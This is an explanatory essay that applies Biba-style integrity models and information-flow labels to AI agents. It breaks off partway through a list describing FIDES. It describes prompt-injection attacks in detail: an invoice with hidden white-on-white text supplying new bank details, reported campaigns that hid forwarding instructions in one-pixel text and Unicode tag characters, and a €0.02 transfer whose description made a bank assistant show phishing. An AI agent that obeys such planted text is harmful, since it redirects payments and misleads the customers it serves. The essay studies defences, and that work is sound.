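# Integrity models from Biba to Clark–Wilson, and what they mean for AI agents

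## What integrity means and how it mirrors confinement

In computer security, integrity is the property that data and programs change only in proper ways. An integrity model sets rules for which programs may read or alter which data, so that material from an untrusted source cannot corrupt the records and software people rely on. Two models dominate the literature, one military and one commercial. Kenneth Biba, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, set out the military model in the 1970s. It ranks programs and data by trustworthiness. David Clark and David Wilson published the commercial model in 1987. It draws on accounting practice and lets important data change only through approved procedures. Both models are now relevant to AI agents, which read text written by strangers and then act, for example by paying a bill.

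Before integrity, the concern was secrecy. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on private data. The service might leak the data to its owner, and Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. The service could write the data to a file in its owner's directory, encode them in the bill for its work, or vary its load on the machine so that another program running at the same time could recover them by timing the machine. Lampson called this last kind of channel, which was not intended for communication, a covert channel. The simplest remedy he considered was to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but he judged this impractical. He preferred a rule that if a confined program calls one the customer does not trust, the called program must also be confined.

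David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, also at MITRE, turned the military's secrecy regulations into formal rules for a whole computer. Under their model, a subject (an active program or process) may not read an object (a passive store of data, such as a file) whose security level is above the subject's clearance. It also may not write to an object below its clearance, since it could then copy a secret where people without clearance could read it. If *sl* is the security level, subject *s* may observe object *o* only if *sl(o) ≤ sl(s)*, and may modify it only if *sl(s) ≤ sl(o)*. Information therefore cannot move to a lower level, even through an untrusted program.

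These rules protect secrecy but not integrity, so someone can falsify records without breaking any of them. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the report that contains Biba's model, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs consult it, and the military's logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it and almost no one should be able to change it, but no single security level allows both. If the database is at the bottom level, everyone can read it, but only the least cleared subjects can change it. If it is at the top, every subject can write to it and hardly any can read it.

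Secrecy depends on where information may go, while integrity depends on where it came from. So Biba's strictest policy reverses the two confidentiality rules, forbidding a subject to read data of lower integrity or write to data of higher integrity.

### Biba's definition and his four kinds of threat

Biba starts with the dictionary definition of integrity as it applies to people. A person has integrity if they behave consistently by some standard, whether or not the standard is good. He applies the same idea to a subsystem, a set of subjects and objects grouped by function or privilege, which has integrity if one can trust it "to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". A payroll program that applies a bonus scheme exactly as its designers specified has integrity in this sense, even if the scheme is foolish.

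The definition assumes that somebody outside the system has already determined that the subsystem behaves properly. The integrity problem is to keep anyone from corrupting it afterwards. That first judgement is familiar work for a payroll program but much harder for a trained model, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights and follows no written specification.

Biba calls an improper modification sabotage, and he sorts the threats by source and by type. An external threat comes from another subsystem, an internal one from the subsystem itself. A direct threat is a write straight into protected data. An indirect threat works through data or code that a malicious party made and the victim then uses. His computer examples fill the four cells:

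| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | One subsystem maliciously overwrites another's database or executable code | One subsystem foists a malicious subroutine on another, which runs it (a Trojan horse) |
| **Internal** | A program modifies its own code | A program overwrites its own code by accident, through a badly initialised pointer (a stored memory address) |

A system can detect a direct attack by checking only the subject that writes and the object it writes to. An indirect attack may pass through several intermediaries, so at every access the system must determine the information's original source and the path it took. Biba compares the two to forms of assault, where stabbing someone is direct and poisoning food that the victim then eats is indirect.

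Biba's policies cover only the external row. He leaves internal threats to program verification, the analysis of a program before it runs, because access control is too coarse to catch them. Access control works at run time and checks only whole accesses, such as a program writing to a file. If a program has permission to write to the file but writes a wrong figure because its author made a mistake, every access was still allowed. Biba thought mistakes were a more likely source of internal threats than malice.

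Lampson had reached the same boundary four years earlier while studying secrecy. He noted that besides leaking data, a service "may not perform as advertised", and he saw no general technical solution to that short of certifying the program. But he added that the customer at least keeps the wrong output as evidence and can claim restitution, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. This helps less when the output is a change to the customer's own books or a payment to a stranger, because the evidence is then useful only to someone with a separate record to compare it with, and restitution depends on finding the stranger.

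### The reference monitor

A policy needs something to enforce it. An earlier study of military computers had proposed the reference monitor, a component that stands between subjects and objects and decides whether to allow each access. The MITRE report lists three properties that it must have:

- It is complete: no subject reaches any object by a route that skips the check.
- It is protected: no unauthorised party can alter it, by malice or by accident.
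- Its behaviour is provably proper: its builders can show that it faithfully enforces the policy it was given.

Protecting the monitor is itself an integrity requirement, so a monitor that enforces an integrity policy also needs an integrity policy to protect it. In a working computer, the monitor is a kernel, a central and localised piece of hardware and software. When Biba wrote, the Air Force programme had already built a kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer and was designing another for Multics, a large time-sharing system. The three properties are still a good test of any safeguard around an AI system. For example, a filter that an attacker can defeat with clever wording is not protected, and one that covers email but not attachments is not complete.

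### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes how an agent, given an objective, can break a task into parts, look for a supplier and complete a transaction with little human intervention. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a request for an ordinary program to do something, such as open a file or send a payment. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text.

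In Biba's vocabulary, the agent is a subject, and the files and messages it reads are objects. Tool calls are an obvious place for a reference monitor, because each one passes through conventional software that could block it.

The classical picture fits less well inside the model. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared always-running personal agents, of which OpenClaw is the best known, with a conventional computer, part by part. An operating system gives each process a region of memory that other processes cannot read. The nearest equivalent in an agent is the context window, the text the model works from at any moment, but nothing in it separates the user's request from the instructions of installed add-ons or the contents of a document. A document therefore carries, in their words, "the same authority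 as the user's instruction".

Biba's report treats executing a program as a form of observing it, because a subject executes a program by reading instructions from an object. With a language model, the converse can also hold, and observing a text may amount to executing it. A mail server treats an email as a passive object, but an agent may follow instructions written in it.

Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in material an agent will read, to get the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The company, which sells email protection, concedes that no complete technical solution exists and treats the attack as a risk to manage.

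Niu and colleagues ran 406 adversarial tasks on three agent platforms with five models, and the overall success rate ranged from 20% to 70% depending on the set-up. Hidden instructions in documents were only one of the four kinds of attack, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the figures do not predict how a current agent would handle an invoice. The tests are more informative about the surrounding software, whose effect depended on the model. A hardened platform cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features that attackers could use. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was about 22% on every platform, so hardening made almost no difference.

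AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 tasks that researchers often use to test defences, plants injected instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. A real attacker can study a defence and design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack, so a defence that stops every attack in a fixed test set may still fail.

### An invoice for €4,800

A company might have an agent that reads supplier invoices arriving by email and pays them from the company's account. The company's data fall into three integrity levels. An integrity level is a label that records how far a subject or object can be trusted not to suffer or cause improper modification. The payment ledger and the supplier master file, which lists each approved supplier and the bank account to pay, are at the top. Staff instructions and purchase orders are in the middle. Incoming email is at the bottom because anyone can write it.

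An AI agent receives an invoice for €4,800 that names a real supplier and quotes a real purchase order. The invoice also contains a line of white text on a white background, which a clerk opening the message would not see, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. An agent that complies might write the new number into the master file, which would misdirect this payment and every later one to the supplier. Or it might leave the file unchanged and put the number directly into the tool call that sends the money.

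The company loses €4,800, but no secret has leaked. The Bell–LaPadula rules would have permitted the change to the master file, because a subject with clearance for the company's finances read a public email at a lower level and then wrote to a file at its own level. In Biba's table the attack is external and indirect. The attacker never touches the master file, and the agent, which has permission to change it, makes the false entry.

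RUSI, a British defence and security institute, published nearly the same case on 2 December 2026 as a hypothetical, in which a very small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000 and hidden text in one of them supplies new bank details. Real attacks already use the separate elements of this case. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executives of the target companies and asked their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000, using a fabricated invoice and a forwarded thread as support. That campaign targeted people, but others also target software. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human users and AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in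 Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by researchers at the security company Zscaler, that hid instructions for agents in web pages, one of them to run a payment scam.

The closest match to the €4,800 invoice is a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026 and reported four days later in *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. Trent (2026) relays the details in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and carried invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own firm, offered a 10% discount that was about to expire to create urgency, and included an invented chain of replies to suggest earlier correspondence.

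The email's code contained a second message that the sender had hidden in two ways. The text was white and one pixel high, in a box of zero width and height. It was also written in Unicode tag characters, which mail programs do not display. Each tag character's code differs from that of an ordinary keyboard character by a fixed amount, so a model may still be able to read text that a person cannot see.

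When Sublime Security tried the emails on several models, some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting it. These tests make the threat credible, but they don't show that any company lost money through an agent.

The hidden sentence told the agent to forward the email, with its PDF attachment unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the recipient's own company. It did not mention bank details. This is a smaller request than the one in the €4,800 invoice, and perhaps a better-judged one, since such an agent routinely forwards invoices. It also attacks integrity without altering any records. An email from a stranger belongs at the lowest integrity level, but once the controller's agent has forwarded it, it reaches accounts payable from a colleague's mailbox, and a clerk may well trust it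 as an instruction from staff. Forwarding has obscured the information's source and path, which Biba thought a system must know at each access to stop an indirect threat.

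## Strict integrity: no reading down, no writing up

Biba's strict integrity policy stops indirect attacks without tracking the history of each piece of data. Every subject and object has a fixed integrity level, and at each access the reference monitor only compares two levels. Biba described two other policies in the same report, but Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that only strict integrity had much lasting influence, and that "the Biba model" usually means this one.

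### Three axioms and a theorem

If *il(x)* is the integrity level of *x*, the policy consists of three axioms:

- A subject *s* may observe an object *o* only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)*. It reads at its own level or above.
- A subject *s* may modify an object *o* only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*. It writes at its own level or below.
- A subject *s₁* may invoke a subject *s₂* only if *il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)*. It calls on subjects at its own level or below.

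Invoking a subject means asking it for a service. Biba treats invocation as a kind of modification because the request changes what the other subject does next. Executing code counts as observing it. A highly trusted program may therefore ask a less trusted one to do a job, but may not run the less trusted code itself.

An integrity level consists of a class, which reflects how much damage an improper change could do, and a set of compartments for areas of work, such as logistics or budget control. One level is at or below another only if its class is no higher and the other level includes all its compartments, so some pairs of levels are incomparable. In Young's example, a subject with compartments A and B can neither read nor write an object with compartments B and C, although both have the same class.

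Biba then shows that these local checks limit where data can move over any number of steps. He defines an information transfer path as a sequence of objects *o₁, …, oₙ₊₁* and a sequence of subjects *s₁, …, sₙ*, in which each subject *sᵢ* observes *oᵢ* and modifies *oᵢ₊₁*. The theorem is that if such a path exists under strict integrity, then *il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁)*, so data never end up at a higher level than the one they started from.

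The proof starts with a single step, in which subject *sᵢ* observed *oᵢ* and modified *oᵢ₊₁*. The first axiom gives *il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ)*, and the second gives *il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ)*. Together, these give *il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ)*. The same holds at every step, and the ordering is transitive, so the last object's integrity level is no higher than the first's.

The proof does not depend on what the subjects do with the data they read. The theorem holds even if they are faulty or malicious, or are language models that obey every instruction they encounter. It does assume that the monitor checks every access and that the assigned levels are correct. In the campaign that Sublime Security reported, an agent would have turned a stranger's email into a message from a colleague by forwarding it. Under strict integrity, the forwarded copy could not have a higher integrity level than the original.

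### The mirror image of Bell–LaPadula

Biba calls strict integrity the "dual" of the military secrecy policy. Information can only move down in trust, just as it can only move up in secrecy under Bell–LaPadula.

This symmetry allows the two policies to be combined. Each subject and object gets an access level *al*, a pair made of its security level and its integrity level. Biba orders the pairs so that *(sl, il) ≤ (sl′, il′)* when *sl ≤ sl′* and *il′ ≤ il*, reversing the order for integrity. A subject may then observe an object only if *al(o) ≤ al(s)* and modify it only if *al(s) ≤ al(o)*. These are the Bell–LaPadula rules with access levels in place of security levels. MITRE already had a method for verifying that a kernel enforced the secrecy rules, and because it worked for any partially ordered set of levels, it could cover both policies at once.

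The combination leaves a subject much less room to work, as this table shows.

| | Object less secret than subject | Equally secret | Object more secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object more trusted** | observe | observe | no access |
| **Equally trusted** | observe | observe and modify | modify |
| **Object less trusted** | no access | modify | modify |

Only the middle cell allows both reading and writing, so a program that needs to do both is confined to data at exactly its own secrecy and integrity levels. The restriction is worse in a tree of folders because secrecy can only rise and integrity can only fall from the root down to the files, so whole branches may become unreadable to a given program. An invoice from a stranger is less secret and less trusted than an agent cleared for the company's finances, so it belongs in the bottom left cell and the agent can neither read nor write it.

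### Biba's reasons and the costs he admitted

Biba recommended strict integrity for Multics, mainly because it gave the strongest protection he thought practical. Its ban on reading down is a serious barrier to planted programs, since a trusted subject cannot run or read anything from a less trusted source. He also valued its simplicity, because theoretical work at the time had shown how hard it was to reason about arbitrary access rules. He thought a simple policy that applied everywhere would be the easiest to enforce in a way that others could certify.

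Biba considered an alternative in which a subject may read low-integrity data but its own integrity level then drops. He found the changing levels undesirable in practice. With fixed levels, a program that tries to read unsuitable data is refused and can continue at the same level.

The ban on reading down makes many objects unreadable to subjects that might have a good use for them. Biba accepted that some organisations would find this too cumbersome. He also saw that the policy adds little when everyone shares the same data. An administrator then has to put those data at the highest level so that all can read them, and this convention, rather than the axiom, is mainly what protects readers.

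Strict integrity also gives little protection against accidents. In the company, it would stop a stranger from changing a supplier's bank details, but it would not stop an authorised program from paying €48,000 instead of €4,800 by mistake.

### No level suits the paying agent

With email at the bottom level and the payment ledger at the top, the company can try giving its agent each of its three levels in turn:

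- At the top, the agent may write to the ledger but may not read the email.
- At the bottom, it may read the email but may not write to the ledger. Nor may it call the payment program, because that would be invoking a more trusted subject.
- In the middle, it may do neither.

Under the theorem, the hidden bank details can pass from the email to the master file, through one or more subjects, only if the master file is at or below the email's level. Placing the master file above the email therefore blocks the attack, but it also blocks the correct amount on a genuine invoice, which has to take the same path. A company that adopted the policy would need people to read invoices, or a separate procedure for raising data to a higher level.

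### Two models and a controller

The agent design closest to strict integrity uses two models. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model that takes instructions from the user and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and reports to the privileged model only that the job is done. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2, without having read any of the email.

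In Biba's terms, the privileged model is a high subject that reads only high data and invokes a low subject, the quarantined model, which the third axiom permits. Willison assumed that the quarantined model might "go rogue at any moment", so the security of the design doesn't depend on its good behaviour. He called the result "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text through to the privileged model would waste the effort.

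Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out a further flaw. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. If the plan is to find the account number in an invoice and send the money there, an attacker can leave the plan unchanged and just get the quarantined model to return the wrong number. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call the general problem within-tool hijacking. Here, the agent calls the right tool with the right amount, but with somebody else's account as the recipient.

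### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' answer, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), was a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the invoice, it would go roughly like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice. The privileged model sees this request and nothing else.
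2. The privileged model writes the whole task as a program in a restricted version of Python.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program step by step.
4. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, it calls the quarantined model and specifies what type of answer to return, such as an account number.
5. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, which CaMeL calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from the email inherits the email's origin.
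6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. If the policy does not allow the call, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

The program in step 2 might be:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
send_money(account, amount)
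```

If the policy for sending money requires an account number from the supplier master file, the interpreter stops at the last line regardless of the hidden text. A better program would extract only the supplier's name from the invoice and look up the account in the master file. An attacker could then no longer redirect the money to their own account. A forged invoice could still affect which approved supplier gets paid, and how much, unless the program also checked the purchase order.

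Even with that lookup, CaMeL departs from strict integrity, because the payment program acts on an amount that a stranger wrote. Biba's first axiom would forbid a top-level program to read it. CaMeL fully follows that axiom only for the planner. Elsewhere, it relies on policies that specify which tool arguments have to come from a trusted source. Relaxing the axiom this way is often sensible. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sending a message, where the recipient has to come from a trusted context but the body may depend on a web search. The drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain many rules in place of Biba's one. A single wrong rule can let an attack through, and a user who has to approve too many exceptions may start approving everything.

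The CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent (cited in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). No injection succeeded within the CaMeL paper's threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

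Others have found that CaMeL adds more overhead. Li and colleagues, who developed ToolFence, found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long to run as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. It also used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000. The main problem was that small models often could not write a program that ran. The worst model produced no usable program in 68% of attempts.

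Within one family of models, the failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger, so a company with a strong planner should expect something closer to the original figures. All these tests used attacks prepared in advance. Narisetty and colleagues warn that similar tests once made other defences look strong, until attackers who knew the defences broke twelve of them. CaMeL should be harder to break, since an attacker's text cannot make its interpreter skip a check, but its weak points would be its policies and the users who approve exceptions.

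Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, comes nearer to strict integrity. It fixes the list of actions before reading anything and requires every recipient, amount and account in that list to appear in the user's request. No attack on CapLite succeeded, and it completed 28.1% of tasks. It could pay the €4,800 invoice only if the user typed in the amount and the account, or confirmed them when asked.

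### Agents that remember

CaMeL plans for a single request, but many agents also save what they learn and use it later, which gives an attacker a second chance. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and save its details, and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saved a false account number on Monday, Tuesday's request looks trustworthy but leads the agent to use that number.

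SPA calls the planner once per request, and the planner writes a complete plan in a language with only six kinds of step. SPA checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Every value has a confidentiality label and an integrity label. A value computed from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Information may flow to a destination only if both labels allow it. This is Biba's product order, applied to data values instead of files. If a plan branches on untrusted data, every step inside the branches becomes untrusted, so a plan to pay whenever an untrusted email says payment is due would fail the check.

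When a request ends, SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its labels and a description. The next day's planner receives only the description, which is enough to find the saved invoice. When the plan runs, SPA restores the value with Monday's labels still attached. The check on Tuesday's plan finds an untrusted account number going into a payment, so SPA rejects the plan before any money moves. It doesn't let the planner try again, because repeated attempts might produce a plan that passes.

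Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. The attack success rate was zero on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version they had split into several requests. With no attack present, the system completed 29.0% of tasks on the original benchmark and 35.3% on the split one, compared with 53.0% and 62.5% for the same system without label checks.

Planning before reading any untrusted text stopped most attacks on AgentDojo even with the checks turned off. Only four of 949 succeeded, all in banking tasks. This is weak evidence against labels, because the benchmark mostly plants instructions, which a planner that reads no untrusted text cannot follow anyway. Labels are the defence against false data that contains no instruction, such as a wrong account number, and the authors acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests the delayed version of that attack.

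### Work that cannot be planned in advance

A planner that cannot look at its data is suited to tasks that Costa and colleagues call data independent, meaning that a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response solve the task whatever the data are. Sending someone the three latest emails qualifies, because the agent can forward them unread. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" does not, because the next action depends on what the list contains. A quarantined model helps when the plan needs a summary or a fact from the data, but not when the choice of tools depends on the data.

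*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the pattern with loops and branches and applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before the first screenshot, the planner writes a program with branches for the different things the screen might show. A quarantined model that can read images then identifies which case applies. This works as long as the planner can foresee the cases.

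*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks, each of which needs a change of plan partway through and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, while three of those models completed between 52% and 60% without a defence. The benchmark deliberately uses tasks of this kind, so the result doesn't show how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary work. It does suggest that AgentDojo overstates how well CaMeL works, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning.

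Paying routine invoices against purchase orders is on the safe side of this line, but answering a supplier who says half the goods are delayed and asks whether the company wants a credit note or a replacement falls outside it.

### Who sets the labels

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the labels are right, and none of the systems can check them. Biba left people outside the system to assign the labels, and his theorem takes their labels as given. A subject's level depends on how far its user can be trusted, and should be no higher than its job requires. An object's level depends on how much harm an improper change to it could do.

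Agent designs usually label the user's request as trusted and all tool output as untrusted. Willison pointed out in 2023 that a user can be tricked into pasting a stranger's text into the request, which the privileged model will then treat as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed version of FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, treats unlabeled data as trusted by default. An untrusted default would be safer, though it would block more legitimate work.

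It is harder to decide how much data one label should cover. Biba warned that enforcement has to be as fine-grained as the policy. A mechanism that controls only whole files cannot enforce a policy that distinguishes between parts of a file. His proposal for Multics handled one such case, a store of messages from different senders, by giving each message its own integrity level.

A bank's transaction database also shouldn't be labeled trusted as a whole, even though it belongs to the bank and outsiders can't log in to it, because anyone who sends a customer money can write in the description field. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe testing this at bunq, a European digital bank, by sending a €0.02 transfer with a carefully worded description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant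 read the description and produced a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions.

The bank had filters, but the text looked too much like an ordinary description for them to catch. Vissers and Van hamme, who work for Blue41, the security company that bunq engaged, report that bunq's fixes resolved the problem. One of their general recommendations is to keep a field out of the assistant's context unless the task needs it.

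Costa and colleagues' design can represent the difference because it allows a separate label on each field of a tool's result. The date and amount of a transfer can be trusted as the bank's own record, while the description stays at the level of whoever typed it. SPA has no labels for single fields, but the SPA paper lists them among the changes that could recover some of the lost tasks. The company with the invoice agent has the same problem in its payment ledger, which is at the top level even though each line may include a payment reference that the supplier made up and the agent copied from an email.

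## Low-water mark: trust falls with what is read

Strict integrity stops a trusted program from reading an untrusted file. Biba's low-water mark policy allows the read but lowers the program's integrity level to that of the file. The idea came from secrecy, where an earlier system had tracked the highest secrecy level among the files a program had read, its high-water mark. Biba tracked the lowest integrity level instead. If subject *s* reads object *o*, the subject's new level is

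*il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))*

When the two levels are incomparable, the minimum is the highest level that is at or below both. The rules for writing and for invoking other subjects are the same as under strict integrity, but they apply to the subject's current level. Suppose the company has a payment program that starts at the top level:

1. It reads a purchase order, which is at the middle level. The program falls to the middle.
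2. It reads a supplier's email, which is at the bottom. The program falls to the bottom.
3. It tries to record a payment in the ledger, which is at the top. The reference monitor refuses.

The monitor would have allowed the program to write to the ledger before step 1. After step 2, the program can't regain that permission, because reading a trusted file never raises its level.

Biba's theorem about information transfer paths still holds. After a subject reads *oᵢ*, its level is at most *il(oᵢ)*, and it may modify *oᵢ₊₁* only if *il(oᵢ₊₁)* is no higher than its own level. The proof in the MITRE report assumes that each access finishes before the next one begins. This is hard to ensure on a real computer, because a program may open a file for writing while it is trusted and still have it open after its level has fallen.

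### A program that locks itself out

Biba thought the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". The set of files a program may change can shrink with every file it reads, so the same code may work one day and fail the next. A program can also block its own work by accident, as the payment program did in step 2 when it read the email and lost access to the ledger it was supposed to update. The only remedy is to reinitialise the program, which restores its level but discards any information it took from the email.

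Biba also described a version in which objects fall too. Any subject may write to any object, and if the subject's level is lower, the object's level drops to match. If an agent that has read a stranger's email puts a false account number into the supplier master file, the file falls to the bottom level. The label now shows that the file may be corrupt, but the false number is still in it. Every program that reads the file also falls, along with everything those programs write. This tendency for labels to fall until everything is marked untrusted is usually called label creep. Biba judged this version ill-suited to a computer system.

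Purdue University's *Integrity* lecture notes point out that letting an object's level fall changes what the level means. A fixed level can describe how important an object is, but a level that falls can only describe the quality of the object's contents, because the master file matters just as much to the company after a stranger's text has got into it.

Biba's third version, the audit policy, keeps the two meanings separate. Each subject and object gets a second label, its corruption level, which falls by the same rules but blocks nothing. The ledger might stay at the top level with a corruption level of "email". An auditor could then see that text from an email may have influenced the ledger, though not which entry it affected or whether it did any harm. Biba noted that a detailed analysis of what a program computed could narrow this down.

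### LOMAC

Fraser (2001), in *LOMAC*, described a low-water mark module that administrators could load into a standard Linux kernel. He wanted protection that ordinary users would tolerate, without roles to choose or settings to adjust at each site. LOMAC had two levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files were high, while users' files, downloads and anything from the network were low. Files kept their levels, but a high process fell to low as soon as it read something low. A network server fell when it received its first message, and an ordinary user's command shell fell when it read that user's settings file, so nobody had to list risky users or servers.

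Some essential programs could not work this way, because their job was to carry low data into high files. LOMAC had a short list of trusted programs that it never demoted, including these:

- `pump` configures the computer's network connection, which means changing system files on the instructions of a remote server.
- `syslogd` copies log messages from low processes into the high system log.
- `sshd` lets administrators log in over the network. Without an exception, they could not change any system settings remotely.
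- `lup`, a tool supplied with LOMAC, copies low files such as software updates into the high area, presumably after an administrator has checked them.

An attacker who took over one of these programs while it was running at the high level could damage the whole system. Two of them constantly communicate with the network, so an attacker would look at these exceptions first.

Other programs failed partway through their work, as Biba had predicted. Fraser (2000), in *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, a message to the developers of the TrustedBSD operating system, gave the example of the command `ps auxw | less`. `ps` lists the running processes and sends the list through a pipe, a channel between programs, to `less`, which displays it. In early prototypes, `ps` read low data, fell to low, and could no longer write to the high pipe, so the screen stayed empty. Fraser instead treated all the programs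 in one command as a single subject, so that they fell together. This worked for commands that users typed but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs.

Stony Brook Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* calls this kind of failure self-revocation. Its Linux module refuses to let a program open a low-integrity file if the resulting drop in the program's level would break something it is already doing. It does so because most programs can handle being unable to open a file, but few can handle losing a permission partway through. The developers of SLIM, another low-water mark module for Linux, explained in *Re: mprotect abuse in slim* that the system can withdraw write access from a running program only in certain simple cases, so SLIM refuses the read in the others. Both modules therefore fall back on strict integrity where lowering a program's level would cause harm.

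LOMAC still had gaps. A process could bypass it by mapping a file into memory, because later changes to the file did not pass through the system calls that LOMAC checked. High processes couldn't use the shared directory for temporary files, so the `emacs` editor and the `gcc` compiler did not run at the high level. An earlier version with three levels protected more of the users' files, but users had to run a different text editor for each level, and Fraser dropped it.

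His evidence that people could live with two levels is an anecdote. He reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to mention it. The scientist, who used the machine only lightly in that period, did not notice for 11 days. LOMAC slowed ordinary work only modestly. Compiling a Linux kernel took 3.1% longer, although some operations, such as starting a program, slowed by about 16%.

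Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, also found that many existing applications would not run under the basic rule of a similar design. They made the exceptions narrower. For example, `sshd` can receive network traffic without dropping to a lower integrity level, but it still drops if it reads a low-integrity file. FreeBSD also offers the low-water mark policy, in a module called *mac_lomac* that administrators can load at boot.

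### One email taints the whole context

A model's context window doesn't isolate inputs from one another, so nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a given tool call. The natural subject for the low-water mark policy is therefore the whole context, with the integrity level of the least trusted text in it.

If the company's three levels were applied literally, the agent would lose access to the ledger before it opened any email. A clerk's request is a staff instruction at the middle level, so an agent that started at the top would drop to that level as soon as it read the request. The usual two labels, trusted for the user's request and untrusted for tool output, avoid this.

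Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay three invoices. The agent opens the first, for €4,800, and its context becomes untrusted. It can still read the other invoices, check the arithmetic and report the totals to the clerk. Strict integrity would not have allowed a trusted agent to do any of this. But the monitor refuses the payment, whether or not the email contains hidden text. It also refuses payments to the other two suppliers, even if the agent found their details in the company's own records before opening the email. A new conversation would restore the agent's level, but the agent would no longer have the amounts it had read.

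Fraser conceded that LOMAC could not distinguish a compromised program from one that had read low data and was still working properly. Likewise, a low-trust label on a model's context does not show whether untrusted text has misled the model. Some researchers try to narrow the taint by estimating which messages influenced an answer and generating it again from those alone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, tracks each argument of a tool call separately and covers influence as well as copied text. If a stranger's email persuades an agent to choose a recipient from the company's address book, the address comes from a trusted source, but the stranger influenced the choice.

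According to the Purdue notes, the low-water mark assumes that subjects do not introduce bad information themselves and are contaminated only by what they read. A model can break this assumption by inventing an account number without having read any untrusted text, and no label on its inputs can catch that error.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, first built a plain low-water mark agent and then designed FIDES to avoid the worst of its lockouts. The plain agent labels every message in the conversation and gives each model response the combined label of everything before it. Before a consequential tool call, such as a payment, a policy engine checks that the label is still trusted. FIDES adds a way to work with untrusted text without reading it:

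1. Software around each tool attaches labels to the tool's results, with a separate label for each field where necessary.
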